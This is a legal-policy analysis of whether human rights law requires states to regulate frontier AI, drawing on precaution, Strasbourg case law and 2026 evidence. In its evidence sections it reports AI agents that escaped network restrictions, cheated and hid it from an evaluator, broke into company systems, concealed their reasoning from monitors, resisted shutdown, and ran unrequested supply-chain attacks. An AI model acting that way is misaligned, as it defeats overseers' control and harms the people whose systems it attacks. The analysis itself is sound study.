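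This disagreement matters for AI. If precaution only permits action, governments could cite it to defend restrictions on dangerous models against a trade complaint, but they would break no rule by doing nothing.

The most demanding interpretation would reverse the burden of proof by requiring a developer to show that its product is safe before releasing it. Judge Christopher Weeramantry defended this idea in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests, arguing that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. The International Court of Justice rejected the idea in Pulp Mills (2010), a dispute about mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court said that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty on the river, but that this did not require Uruguay to prove the mills harmless.

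Druzin and colleagues would like AI developers to bear the burden of proof, because developers should understand their own systems before putting them on the market. Druzin and colleagues concede that this interpretation does not yet have enough international support. A legislature can impose the burden by statute, as many do for new medicines, but a claimant cannot assume that international law already imposes it.

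### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues use these materials to argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They reason that precaution is a general principle of international law that applies beyond environmental law, and that it forms part of the state's positive obligation to protect life. They describe extinction through AI as a grave and irreversible danger whose probability is uncertain, and conclude that states must act now, without waiting for scientists to agree.

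To support applying the precautionary principle beyond the environment, they cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and a WTO agreement that allows provisional health measures when evidence is insufficient. They also argue that the principle was always meant to protect people. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, a forerunner of the Rio Declaration, calls both the natural and the man-made environment essential to human rights, including the right to life.

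This is a reasonable argument about the principle's purpose. It would be strange if states had to take precautions against a factory that might poison a town but could ignore software that might do the same. But governments extended precaution to other fields one at a time, usually by treaty, and none of the treaties this argument relies on requires precautions against human extinction through AI. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks general international law confines the principle to the environment. They also cite a 1998 WTO ruling that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation" outside environmental law.

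Druzin and colleagues may not need a general principle, because a claimant can rely directly on the right to life if human rights courts treat precaution as part of due diligence. They have better authority for this argument. Besides the general comment and the Inter-American opinion, they cite Strasbourg judgments on dangerous activities, such as Öneryıldız, which concerned an explosion at a rubbish tip. They also quote Yuval Shany, lead author of general comment 36, who said during its drafting that states must deal with the causes of a violation, because intervening at the last minute would be like closing the stable door after the horse has bolted.

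Cannavacciuolo, which Druzin and colleagues do not cite, supports their argument better than Billy does, but it does not fully solve their problem. The judges in the rubbish tip and toxic waste cases already knew from experience that tips can explode and that toxic waste makes people ill. They were uncertain about when the harm would occur or whom it would affect. All the Strasbourg judgments that Druzin and colleagues rely on concerned types of disaster that had already happened somewhere.

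Extinction is serious and irreversible, so the main difficulty with AI is the uncertainty. Druzin and colleagues distinguish between risks that scientists agree exist, risks they accept as possible but whose likelihood is unclear, and threats whose existence they dispute. Druzin and colleagues put extinction from AI in the last group, which is candid but makes their task harder. Uncertainty alone cannot trigger a duty, or states would have to protect people from every imaginable disaster. The seabed chamber asked for plausible indications of risk, and the Strasbourg court asked for an ascertainable risk.

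A German case about another extinction scenario gives some idea of the minimum evidence required. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to intervene because she feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create black holes that destroyed the Earth. The court held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could at least conceivably cause it, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. The decision was made under the German constitution and does not bind human rights bodies, but they would probably require something similar. Besides describing how terrible the result would be, a claimant would have to explain how an AI system could escape control and kill people, with evidence for the steps.

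Druzin and colleagues rely largely on the number of leading researchers who are alarmed. This is probably enough if precaution only has to justify regulation, since under the WTO rulings even a respected minority of scientists would be enough. It is less clear that a government must act on the researchers' alarm when other qualified experts disagree.

The conclusion that states must "regulate" AI also covers a wide range of measures, and Druzin and colleagues do not say what form regulation should take. In cases of scientific uncertainty, courts have most clearly required governments to investigate the danger, assess it and inform the public. Failures to do so decided Tătar and counted heavily against Italy in Cannavacciuolo. Under the existing case law, a claim that a state must require safety assessments of frontier models would have a much better chance than a claim that it must stop their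 development.

### The benefits that precaution might cost

John McGinnis, an American law professor, thinks precaution gives too little weight to the benefits that regulation would prevent. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, but that there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk. He would postpone any regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), an influential critique of the precautionary principle. Sunstein argued that a strong version of the principle is paralysing, because regulation and inaction both carry risks and it would forbid both.

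Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein made an exception for catastrophes. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases, he thought a large margin of safety made sense and regulators needed less evidence than usual that harm was probable. He thought they should still choose the least costly way of achieving their aim, but need not first show that the expected benefits exceed the costs. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is similar, since it refers to cost-effective measures and does not require a full comparison of costs and benefits.

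The reply shows that McGinnis cannot use Sunstein to reject all precautions against AI catastrophe, but it does not fully answer the objection about benefits. If AI helped researchers find a new antibiotic two years sooner, delaying the AI would mean that patients died whom the drug could have saved, and they have a right to life too. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, has encouraged states to use AI to protect that right. A court would therefore have to compare possible deaths on both sides, and could not treat the lost benefits as only lost company profits.

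A country that regulates too strictly can relax its rules later, though too late for patients who died in the meantime, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction. This difference is a good reason for precautions that delay useful products only slightly, such as testing before release. It is a weaker reason for a long halt in all AI development, which could lead to many deaths and for which a court would want better evidence of the danger.

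McGinnis's advice to wait also assumes that regulators will learn more in time to act on it. In the Terra dei Fuochi, the authorities knew about the dumping for about two decades before they began to map the pollution systematically. A government that postponed AI regulation for lack of evidence would at least have to make sure someone was collecting it.

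## Whether the evidence on AI meets the legal standard

In 2026, scientists, governments and AI companies produced a good deal of evidence about the dangers of AI, and a claimant could put most of it before a court. Its weight would depend partly on who produced it. In Congo v Uganda (2005), the International Court of Justice said it would be cautious about evidence prepared specially for the case and would prefer evidence from people with direct knowledge of events. It said it would also pay particular attention to statements by a state's representatives that went against the state's interests. Human rights courts have their own rules of evidence, but would probably make similar distinctions.

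### Scientific assessments

Official scientific reports would probably be the most important evidence. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice relied mainly on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the states participating in the proceedings accepted as the best available science. Two expert bodies have produced roughly comparable reports on AI.

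*International AI Safety Report 2026* is the latest in a series that governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They found that criminals and groups associated with states were using AI tools in cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues thought in February, before the Hugging Face incident, that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control, though the systems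 were improving.

A government could not easily dismiss the report as alarmist, because its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, two computer scientists who have criticised the usual ways of estimating extinction risk. But the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so it is better evidence of what governments could have known than of what they accept. Australia could hardly claim not to know of the findings, since its Department of Industry publicises them in *International AI safety report 2026* and names Australia's representative on the advisory panel. China, the United Kingdom and the EU are also listed as having nominated representatives, but the United States is not.

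The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025 and appointed its 40 members. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), all 193 UN member states received the report. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel, called it "the moment the world stops being able to say it didn't know". States' knowledge matters legally because a state breaches its duty to protect life only if it knew or should have known of the danger. Some leaders have since gone further. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security.

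It is less clear what danger the Panel has warned states about. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as reported in Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* and by many other outlets. The absence of a guarantee does not prove that a risk is real, since engineers cannot guarantee that a dam will never burst either. A claimant could make better use of what the Panel has found. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* adds that some systems in laboratory settings violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

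A government's lawyers would probably attack the Panel's independence. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the members for publishing no declarations of interests and smoothing over their disagreements. It also points out that the Panel relied heavily on developers' data after warning against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems. The paper compares the Panel with the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line, and treats that approval as the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. In court, however, the approval is an advantage, because a government can hardly dispute a text it has approved. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, which protects the members from political pressure but leaves states freer to contest the findings.

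### Government tests and company admissions

A government that has tested AI models itself will find it difficult to plead ignorance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from 10% in early 2024, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That result is now out of date, and in September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs by tampering with software that others would install, without being asked to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

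This would be awkward for the British government, whose experts produced the result. But the testers had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber requests, and the targets were not real. A court would also want to know how the model behaves with its safeguards on, which a test without them cannot show.

OpenAI also acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its internal safety rules. In the 2025 version of those rules, this level covered a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

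A court would take OpenAI's admission seriously because companies rarely say that their own products are dangerous. The admission is not entirely against OpenAI's interests, though, because a warning about how powerful a model is also advertises it. No state made the admission, so it would mainly help to show that the United States, where OpenAI is based, should have known of the danger.

Reports of what company staff say in private are much weaker evidence. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats an Axios story that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that some of the companies' unreleased models are safe to release. Some of these models reportedly conceal their reasoning from the people monitoring them. This would be important if true, but the sources are anonymous, and a court would give the story little weight unless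 one of them testified.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident would be the most useful single piece of evidence, because it happened on real systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

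*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) offers two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. The first explanation is a weak defence for a state that hosted the company and did not require that security, though a government would prefer it because it would mean that better security would solve the problem.

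Unlike the woman who feared the Large Hadron Collider, someone suing over loss of control could now describe part of how the disaster might happen, by pointing to agents that escaped their restrictions, acted together and hid what they had done. The claimant would still have to explain how such agents might kill people. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, which does not suggest they intended to hurt anyone, and these accounts include no injuries. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refuses to treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

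The Panel's preliminary report links severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal, to chatbots that reinforce whatever their users believe. Relatives of those who died might have a good claim against a state that ignored this danger. But a court could learn almost nothing from these deaths about whether AI agents could cause a catastrophe.

### Surveys and forecasts

A claimant who alleges a risk of extinction will probably want to cite the researchers who fear it. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, a quarter gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. In a 2022 survey, estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

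Even the survey's median is hard to use in court, because the survey does not separate extinction from "extreme disempowerment". Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, and the right to life would then be the wrong basis for a claim.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a larger exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has a similar problem. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds, reading each other's reasons in between. They judged 18 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Even with cost-effective countermeasures, they put five above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks. But a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or very grave damage to democracy or privacy, so a market crash could qualify without killing anyone.

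Survey answers also depend on how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of researchers, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across differently worded questions. Dietterich explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the results would make the profession look more worried than it is.

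Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI, unlike almost all other forecasts policymakers see, do not come from any validated model or method. Insurers can price the risk of house fires using records of past fires, but there are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

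A government could build a strong defence from this evidence. It would argue that the forecasts differ by a factor of hundreds and record opinions rather than measurements, and that the incidents so far are nowhere near mass death. It could also quote members of the UN Panel. Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that several of them criticised apocalyptic language in September. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the latter.

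This defence works well against any particular number, so a claimant would be unwise to rest her case on one. It works less well against the claim that the state should have investigated. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence. The UN Panel reported that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that safety tools often depend on limited test data from the companies. Under Cannavacciuolo, a government in that position could hardly use its own ignorance as a defence.

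### A comparison with industrial safety limits

A claimant might argue that even a small probability of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. If an event that kills everyone has a 1% chance of happening over 20 years, each person's risk of dying in it is also 1%, or about 1 in 2,000 a year.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, normally regards an industrial activity as unacceptable if it exposes members of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 (*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, 2001). It regards a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Over 20 years, the limits correspond to a chance of extinction of about 0.2% and 0.002%.

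In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave 0.38%. The table is based on the assumption that the risk is the same every year.

| | Chance of extinction | Period | Yearly risk to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
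| HSE limit for a broadly acceptable risk | 0.002% | 20 years | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.38% | To 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| HSE limit for a tolerable risk to the public | 0.2% | 20 years | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI experts in 2022 | 3% | To 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 |
| The worked example | 1% | 20 years | 1 in 2,000 |

A regulator that treated AI like a chemical plant would have to call the risk unacceptable if it used the experts' figure, but could tolerate the risk on the superforecasters' figure if developers did everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. The comparison therefore cannot settle a case in which the parties disagree about which forecast to believe. But "only 1%" is still a poor answer from a government, since Britain would not normally let a factory impose a risk that high on its neighbours.

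Human rights courts use tests with words such as "real" and "foreseeable", and judges have avoided turning these into percentages. In Saadi v Italy (2008), a deportation case, the Strasbourg court refused to require proof that torture was "more likely than not", but it did not say how likely torture had to be. In Cannavacciuolo, it found a violation without calculating anyone's chance of dying.

There are good reasons for this. The HSE's limits are useful where engineers can estimate how often a valve or a pipe will fail, and nobody has comparable data on AI. A court also has to judge what the government did. A government that required thorough testing and every other reasonable precaution might have met its duty even though a 1% risk remained, while one that knew of a cheap remedy and ignored it might breach its duty over a much smaller risk.

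### Infrastructure, weapons and extinction

The case is strongest for cyberattacks on infrastructure, because such attacks already endanger lives without AI. In 2025, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a 2024 ransomware attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death. Human criminals carried out that attack, but the Hugging Face incident and the tests on Astra suggest that AI agents can attack computer systems too, sometimes without anyone asking them to. This should meet the UN Human Rights Committee's standard of a reasonably foreseeable threat.

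It might also meet the standard in Cannavacciuolo, at least for people who depend on a particular system that the authorities know to be vulnerable, such as the patients of one hospital. Electricity users in general would find it harder to show that the danger was close enough to them. The Osman test would require a specific warning that an attack was about to endanger identifiable people.

For weapons, pathogens can kill and some people would use them, but it is uncertain how much AI would help. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, after trying and failing to make effective biological weapons. Its failure also shows how hard it is to make such weapons in practice. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues saw substantial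 uncertainty about how far AI increases the real-world risk, given these practical barriers.

In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal The Lancet concluded that malicious use of AI, particularly to create biological weapons, could lead to human extinction by 2100. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission thought the probability low, and Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* reports that the commission was not making a prediction.

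The threat is probably foreseeable enough to meet the UN Human Rights Committee's standard, since several companies anticipated it and added safeguards. It is less certain that the threat is "ascertainable" in the Strasbourg court's sense, because nobody has yet properly measured how much help the models give. The Osman test would again require warning of a particular attack.

Extinction through loss of control over AI would fail the Osman test, and almost certainly the Cannavacciuolo test, because no one can show that it is close in time. The UN Human Rights Committee's wording is broad enough to cover it. But after Teitiota and Billy, a claimant would have to persuade the Committee that little time was left to act, and experts disagree about whether that is true.

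The evidence seems to meet the lower, precautionary standard of plausible indications of a risk, if a court would apply that standard outside environmental law. A claimant who wants compulsory testing of frontier models has little reason to make extinction her main argument. She has much better evidence of dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and testing for those would serve the same purpose.

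## What a state must do to meet the duty

A claimant who shows that a danger was serious enough must still say what the government should have done about it. Human rights treaties do not list safety measures, so courts have derived them from past disasters by asking what a government taking reasonable care would have done. Their most detailed answer came in a case about a rubbish tip in Istanbul.

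### The explosion at Ümraniye

The rubbish tip opened in the early 1970s on a hillside in Istanbul's Ümraniye district. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 km away, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). People who had moved to Istanbul from poorer regions gradually built homes around the tip without permission, some about fifty metres from the refuse. Maşallah Öneryıldız built his in 1988 and lived there with twelve close relatives.

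In 1991 the district council asked a court to appoint experts to inspect the tip. They reported on 7 May that rotting waste gives off methane, that methane can explode when mixed with air in a certain proportion, and that the tip had no safeguards against an explosion. The prime minister's environment office urged the local authorities to fix the problems. Three councils, including the city council, instead applied to have the report set aside because the experts had written it without telling them, then let the application lapse. When the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court in 1992 to close the tip temporarily, the city council opposed him and said that it had invited bids for a plan to redevelop the site.

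The district had announced that dumping would end on 15 May 1993. On 28 April the methane exploded, and a landslide of refuse buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. A Turkish court convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties and gave each a suspended fine worth about €9.70.

Seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. In paragraph 90 of their judgment, they held that a state must regulate a dangerous activity to suit its special features, particularly the level of risk to human life. The rules must cover the activity's licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. They must also oblige everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people, and provide procedures for finding faults in the process and errors by those responsible. The judges particularly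 emphasised the public's right to information.

Turkey's rules already required the rubbish tip to have a system for releasing gas safely. Turkey violated the right to life partly because the authorities ran the tip in breach of these rules and had no coherent system of supervision. A government is therefore unlikely to meet the duty by passing a well-drafted AI statute that it does not enforce.

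Turkey also argued that cleaning up the city's waste was a large and expensive task. The Court accepted that it must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and that they have wide discretion in difficult social and technical matters. But it thought that installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective without costing the state too much. Warning the residents would not have been enough without such practical measures.

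The Court found a separate violation in Turkey's response to the deaths. Turkey had investigated promptly, but it prosecuted the mayors only for negligence in their duties, and the trial never dealt with their possible responsibility for the deaths. The Court held that when a dangerous activity kills people, the authorities must begin an independent investigation without waiting for a complaint. Criminal penalties must be possible if officials fully realised what was likely to happen and failed to act.

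The tip differs from frontier AI in two important ways. First, the authorities had set up the tip themselves, and the Court cited this as a reason for holding them to their duty. This probably would not defeat a claim about AI, because human rights bodies have also found violations over private activities, such as the spraying by large farms in Portillo Cáceres. The second difference is a bigger problem. Engineers knew how to make a rubbish tip safe, and Turkish regulations already contained the remedy. Nobody knows of an equally reliable remedy for an AI system that pursues its own aims, so a claimant would find it harder to name the measure that a careful government would have taken.

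### How much freedom governments have

In Budayeva v Russia (2008), the Strasbourg court applied the same principles to a natural hazard. Mudslides regularly threatened Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus. After one damaged the town's protective dam in 1999, a state research institute urged officials to repair it, or at least to set up observation posts to warn residents. The officials did neither. When a series of mudslides struck in July 2000, residents who had gone home after the first had no warning of the next, which killed Vladimir Budayev, the husband of one of the applicants.

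The Court found a violation of the right to life, and it gave particular weight to the missing observation posts. Without them, officials could not judge when a mudslide would come or how strong it would be. The same reasoning would apply to a government that could not detect when a model had acquired a dangerous ability or when agents had escaped their restrictions.

The Court also explained that the state can normally choose how to meet its duty. A government that fails to take a particular measure, even one that its own law provides for, may still meet its duty by another. A claimant might therefore prove that a licensing system would reduce the danger from AI and still lose, because the government had chosen inspections and heavy fines instead.

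Governments have the most freedom when they respond to natural events beyond human control, and less when people create the danger. People create the risks from AI. Even if a model acted against its developers' wishes, the developers would have chosen to train it and the government would have allowed them to.

The UN Human Rights Committee similarly limits the duty in paragraph 21 of its general comment 36. States owe due diligence against threats from private parties, which means taking reasonable measures that do not put a disproportionate burden on the state itself. A rule that made developers pay for safety tests would cost the treasury little, so a government would be more likely to object that it would lose investment or a military advantage to its rivals. It is unclear how much weight a court would give that objection, but it would be stronger against a long halt than against a few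 weeks of testing.

### Stricter standards for climate change

Since 2024, international courts have demanded more of governments on climate change. In KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland's climate policy violated the right to private and family life. Under paragraph 550 of the judgment, a state should set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions it can still produce, set intermediate targets, show whether it is meeting them, update them using the best available evidence, and act in good time and consistently.

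The Court gave governments little freedom over whether to set adequate targets, but much more over how to meet them. It judges the policy as a whole, so failing on one item is not necessarily a violation. Switzerland had not properly quantified its remaining emissions and had missed its 2020 target.

Some of this would transfer easily to AI. A government could set safety goals for frontier models, publish evidence of whether developers meet them, and revise them as the models improve. But emissions can be measured in tonnes, and states have agreed on a temperature goal from which they can derive national targets. The danger of an AI model has no comparable unit and no agreed limit. A court could ask whether a government had a serious policy, but would have difficulty finding that the policy was too weak.

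The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in an advisory opinion that Chile and Colombia had requested. It called for "enhanced due diligence" in the climate emergency. The official summary, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), lists nine elements:

- a thorough assessment of the risks
- ambitious preventive measures against the worst scenarios
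- use of the best available science
- attention to human rights in every climate policy, so that the policy does not make people more vulnerable
- continuous monitoring of the measures
- strict respect for rights to information, participation and access to justice
- transparency and accountability
- regulation and supervision of companies' due diligence
- closer international cooperation, including on technology and finance

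In *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, Celorio (2025) says the Inter-American Court made history by establishing this standard, and Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025) describes the opinion as a turning point. The opinion is not binding in itself, but the court wants every member of the Organization of American States, including the United States, to take it into account. The list would need little editing to serve as an AI policy. It is harder to say whether the higher standard applies outside the climate emergency, which the court defined by the urgency of action, the severity of the effects and the complexity of the response. A claimant could argue that AI meets all three criteria, but the judges also relied on a large body of science that states widely accept.

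In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that states have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment, and made explicit the importance of science in meeting it. The court described this as a duty of due diligence, which includes assessing risks, notifying and consulting other states, and taking precautionary measures where necessary. States with greater capabilities must do more, which for AI would mean above all the United States and China.

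The judges called the standard for protecting the climate system "stringent" because, as they said in paragraph 137, the specific character of the risk was "indisputably established". The risk of extinction through AI is disputed. The duty also concerns environmental harm rather than human rights, so it would cover AI directly only if the AI damaged the environment, for example by causing a chemical plant to leak. The opinion therefore gives better support for applying the ordinary elements of due diligence to AI than for applying a stringent standard.

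### Assessing the danger before authorising the activity

The most useful climate case for AI is *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, which the applicants lost in the European Court of Human Rights on 28 October 2025. In 2016 Norway had granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six young activists complained that the government had not first assessed the effect on the climate, including emissions from burning the fuel abroad. A panel of seven judges unanimously found no violation. *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) explains that the panel considered the case under the right to private and family life. The panel did not think it necessary to examine the right to life.

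In reaching this result, the panel stated a duty that would help a claimant in a case about AI. Before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that may expose people to serious harm from climate change, there must be an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment, made in good faith and based on the best available science. For oil and gas, the assessment must at least estimate the emissions, including those abroad. The authorities must also check that the project is compatible with their legal obligations and consult the public while all options are still open. The panel derived this duty partly from the precautionary principle and from the grave and irreversible nature of the risks.

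Norway won because its licensing has several stages. The panel agreed that the assessment before the 2016 licences had been incomplete. But a company with an exploration licence needs separate approval to extract oil, and the government had promised to assess emissions before giving that approval. The panel relied on this promise even though the ministry had apparently approved several earlier projects without such an assessment. It warned that frequent exemptions could defeat the purpose of the duty.

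The Norwegian case is weak support for a government that wants to wait until a company is about to release a model. Most of the harm in that case would come from burning the oil, which happens only after extraction. An AI system can do harm before its release, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did while OpenAI was still training and testing them. If an assessment is meant to inform a decision while the harm is still avoidable, some assessment of a frontier model should take place before the most dangerous stages of training, and certainly before the company lets agents work on its own systems.

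### The UN human rights office on AI

The UN human rights office applied due diligence directly to AI in its June 2026 report, A/HRC/62/33. The office uses the term to mean a continuing process of checking for harm to people, like the one Türk wants companies to carry out, rather than the courts' standard of care. It expects states to carry out this process as well. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes the process as the report's central concept.

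CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises the UN human rights office's recommendations. States should require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use. They must regulate private businesses throughout the supply chain, including developers and infrastructure providers. In higher-risk areas, regulators should have the power to investigate and order independent audits. The office also wants public registers of the AI that government bodies use, and a right to contest decisions made with its help.

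The office thinks states should refrain from deploying certain AI systems, or prohibit particular uses, where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. This is close to what people worried about catastrophic risk want, but the office singles out policing, borders, migration, welfare and military uses as areas where the precautionary principle may require stricter limits. CADE Project's account does not mention frontier models or extinction, and most of the harms in it are familiar, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions about benefits. Because the recommendation is about deployment, it also would not clearly stop a company from training a model it had no plans to release.

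The report has less authority than a general comment because it comes from UN officials rather than the committee that monitors a treaty. It is useful to a claimant mainly because the office treats audits and supervision of AI developers as part of the existing duty to protect rights. A court could apply that reasoning to more serious dangers, where audits are presumably needed more.

### A checklist for frontier AI

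The table applies these authorities to seven measures that a claimant might ask for. It assumes that a court has already accepted that the danger is serious enough.

| Measure | What it could mean for frontier AI | Support in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Developers need permission to train or release the most capable models | Strong if frontier AI counts as a dangerous activity, but states may choose an equivalent |
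| Independent testing before release | Outside experts test for dangerous abilities and for loss of control | Strong for testing, moderate for using outsiders |
| Security | Developers protect models from theft and keep agents contained | Moderate to strong |
| Incident reporting | Developers promptly tell a regulator about escapes and near misses | Moderate |
| Emergency plans | Operators can run essential services manually, and officials know how to have a system shut down | Strong for infrastructure, weaker for loss of control |
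| Public information | The government publishes the main risks and test results | Strong |
| Investigation | An independent body finds out what went wrong and who was responsible | Strong after deaths, weak before them |

Licensing is the first item in the Öneryıldız list, so the wording strongly supports a duty to license dangerous activities. It is uncertain whether training a model counts as one. The Strasbourg court has no fixed definition of a dangerous activity, and has applied the idea to waste, mines and industrial sites, where the danger is physical. It could plausibly extend the idea to a model that can attack a hospital's computers, but not to an ordinary chatbot. Even if it did, a government could cite Budayeva to argue that compulsory standards with strong supervision protect people as well as a licence would.

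On testing, Greenpeace Nordic gives good support for requiring an assessment before the authorities decide, but less for requiring that the assessment be independent. In Norway, the oil company itself prepares the final assessment. The judges accepted this because the law requires the company to use relevant and up-to-date information and others can challenge the result. A state might therefore meet its duty by letting AI companies test their own models if a competent regulator checked the work. The case for outside testers is stronger for AI than for oil, because anyone can estimate the emissions from a barrel of oil, but few people outside an AI company can find out what an unreleased model does.

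"Security" in Öneryıldız referred to an unsafe site, not computer networks. Keeping AI agents inside their testing environment is a fair equivalent of keeping methane from exploding. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft goes further beyond the Court's meaning. The duty in the general comment to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors supports this protection, at least for a model that could help someone build such a weapon.

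No comparable case has required companies to report near misses. The closest authority is Öneryıldız, which requires procedures for identifying shortcomings and errors. It is hard to see how a regulator could identify these in frontier AI if companies could keep their accidents secret, so a court might well infer a duty to report. A government could reply that its inspectors would find the same information, but this would be convincing only if the inspectors had regular access to the companies' systems.

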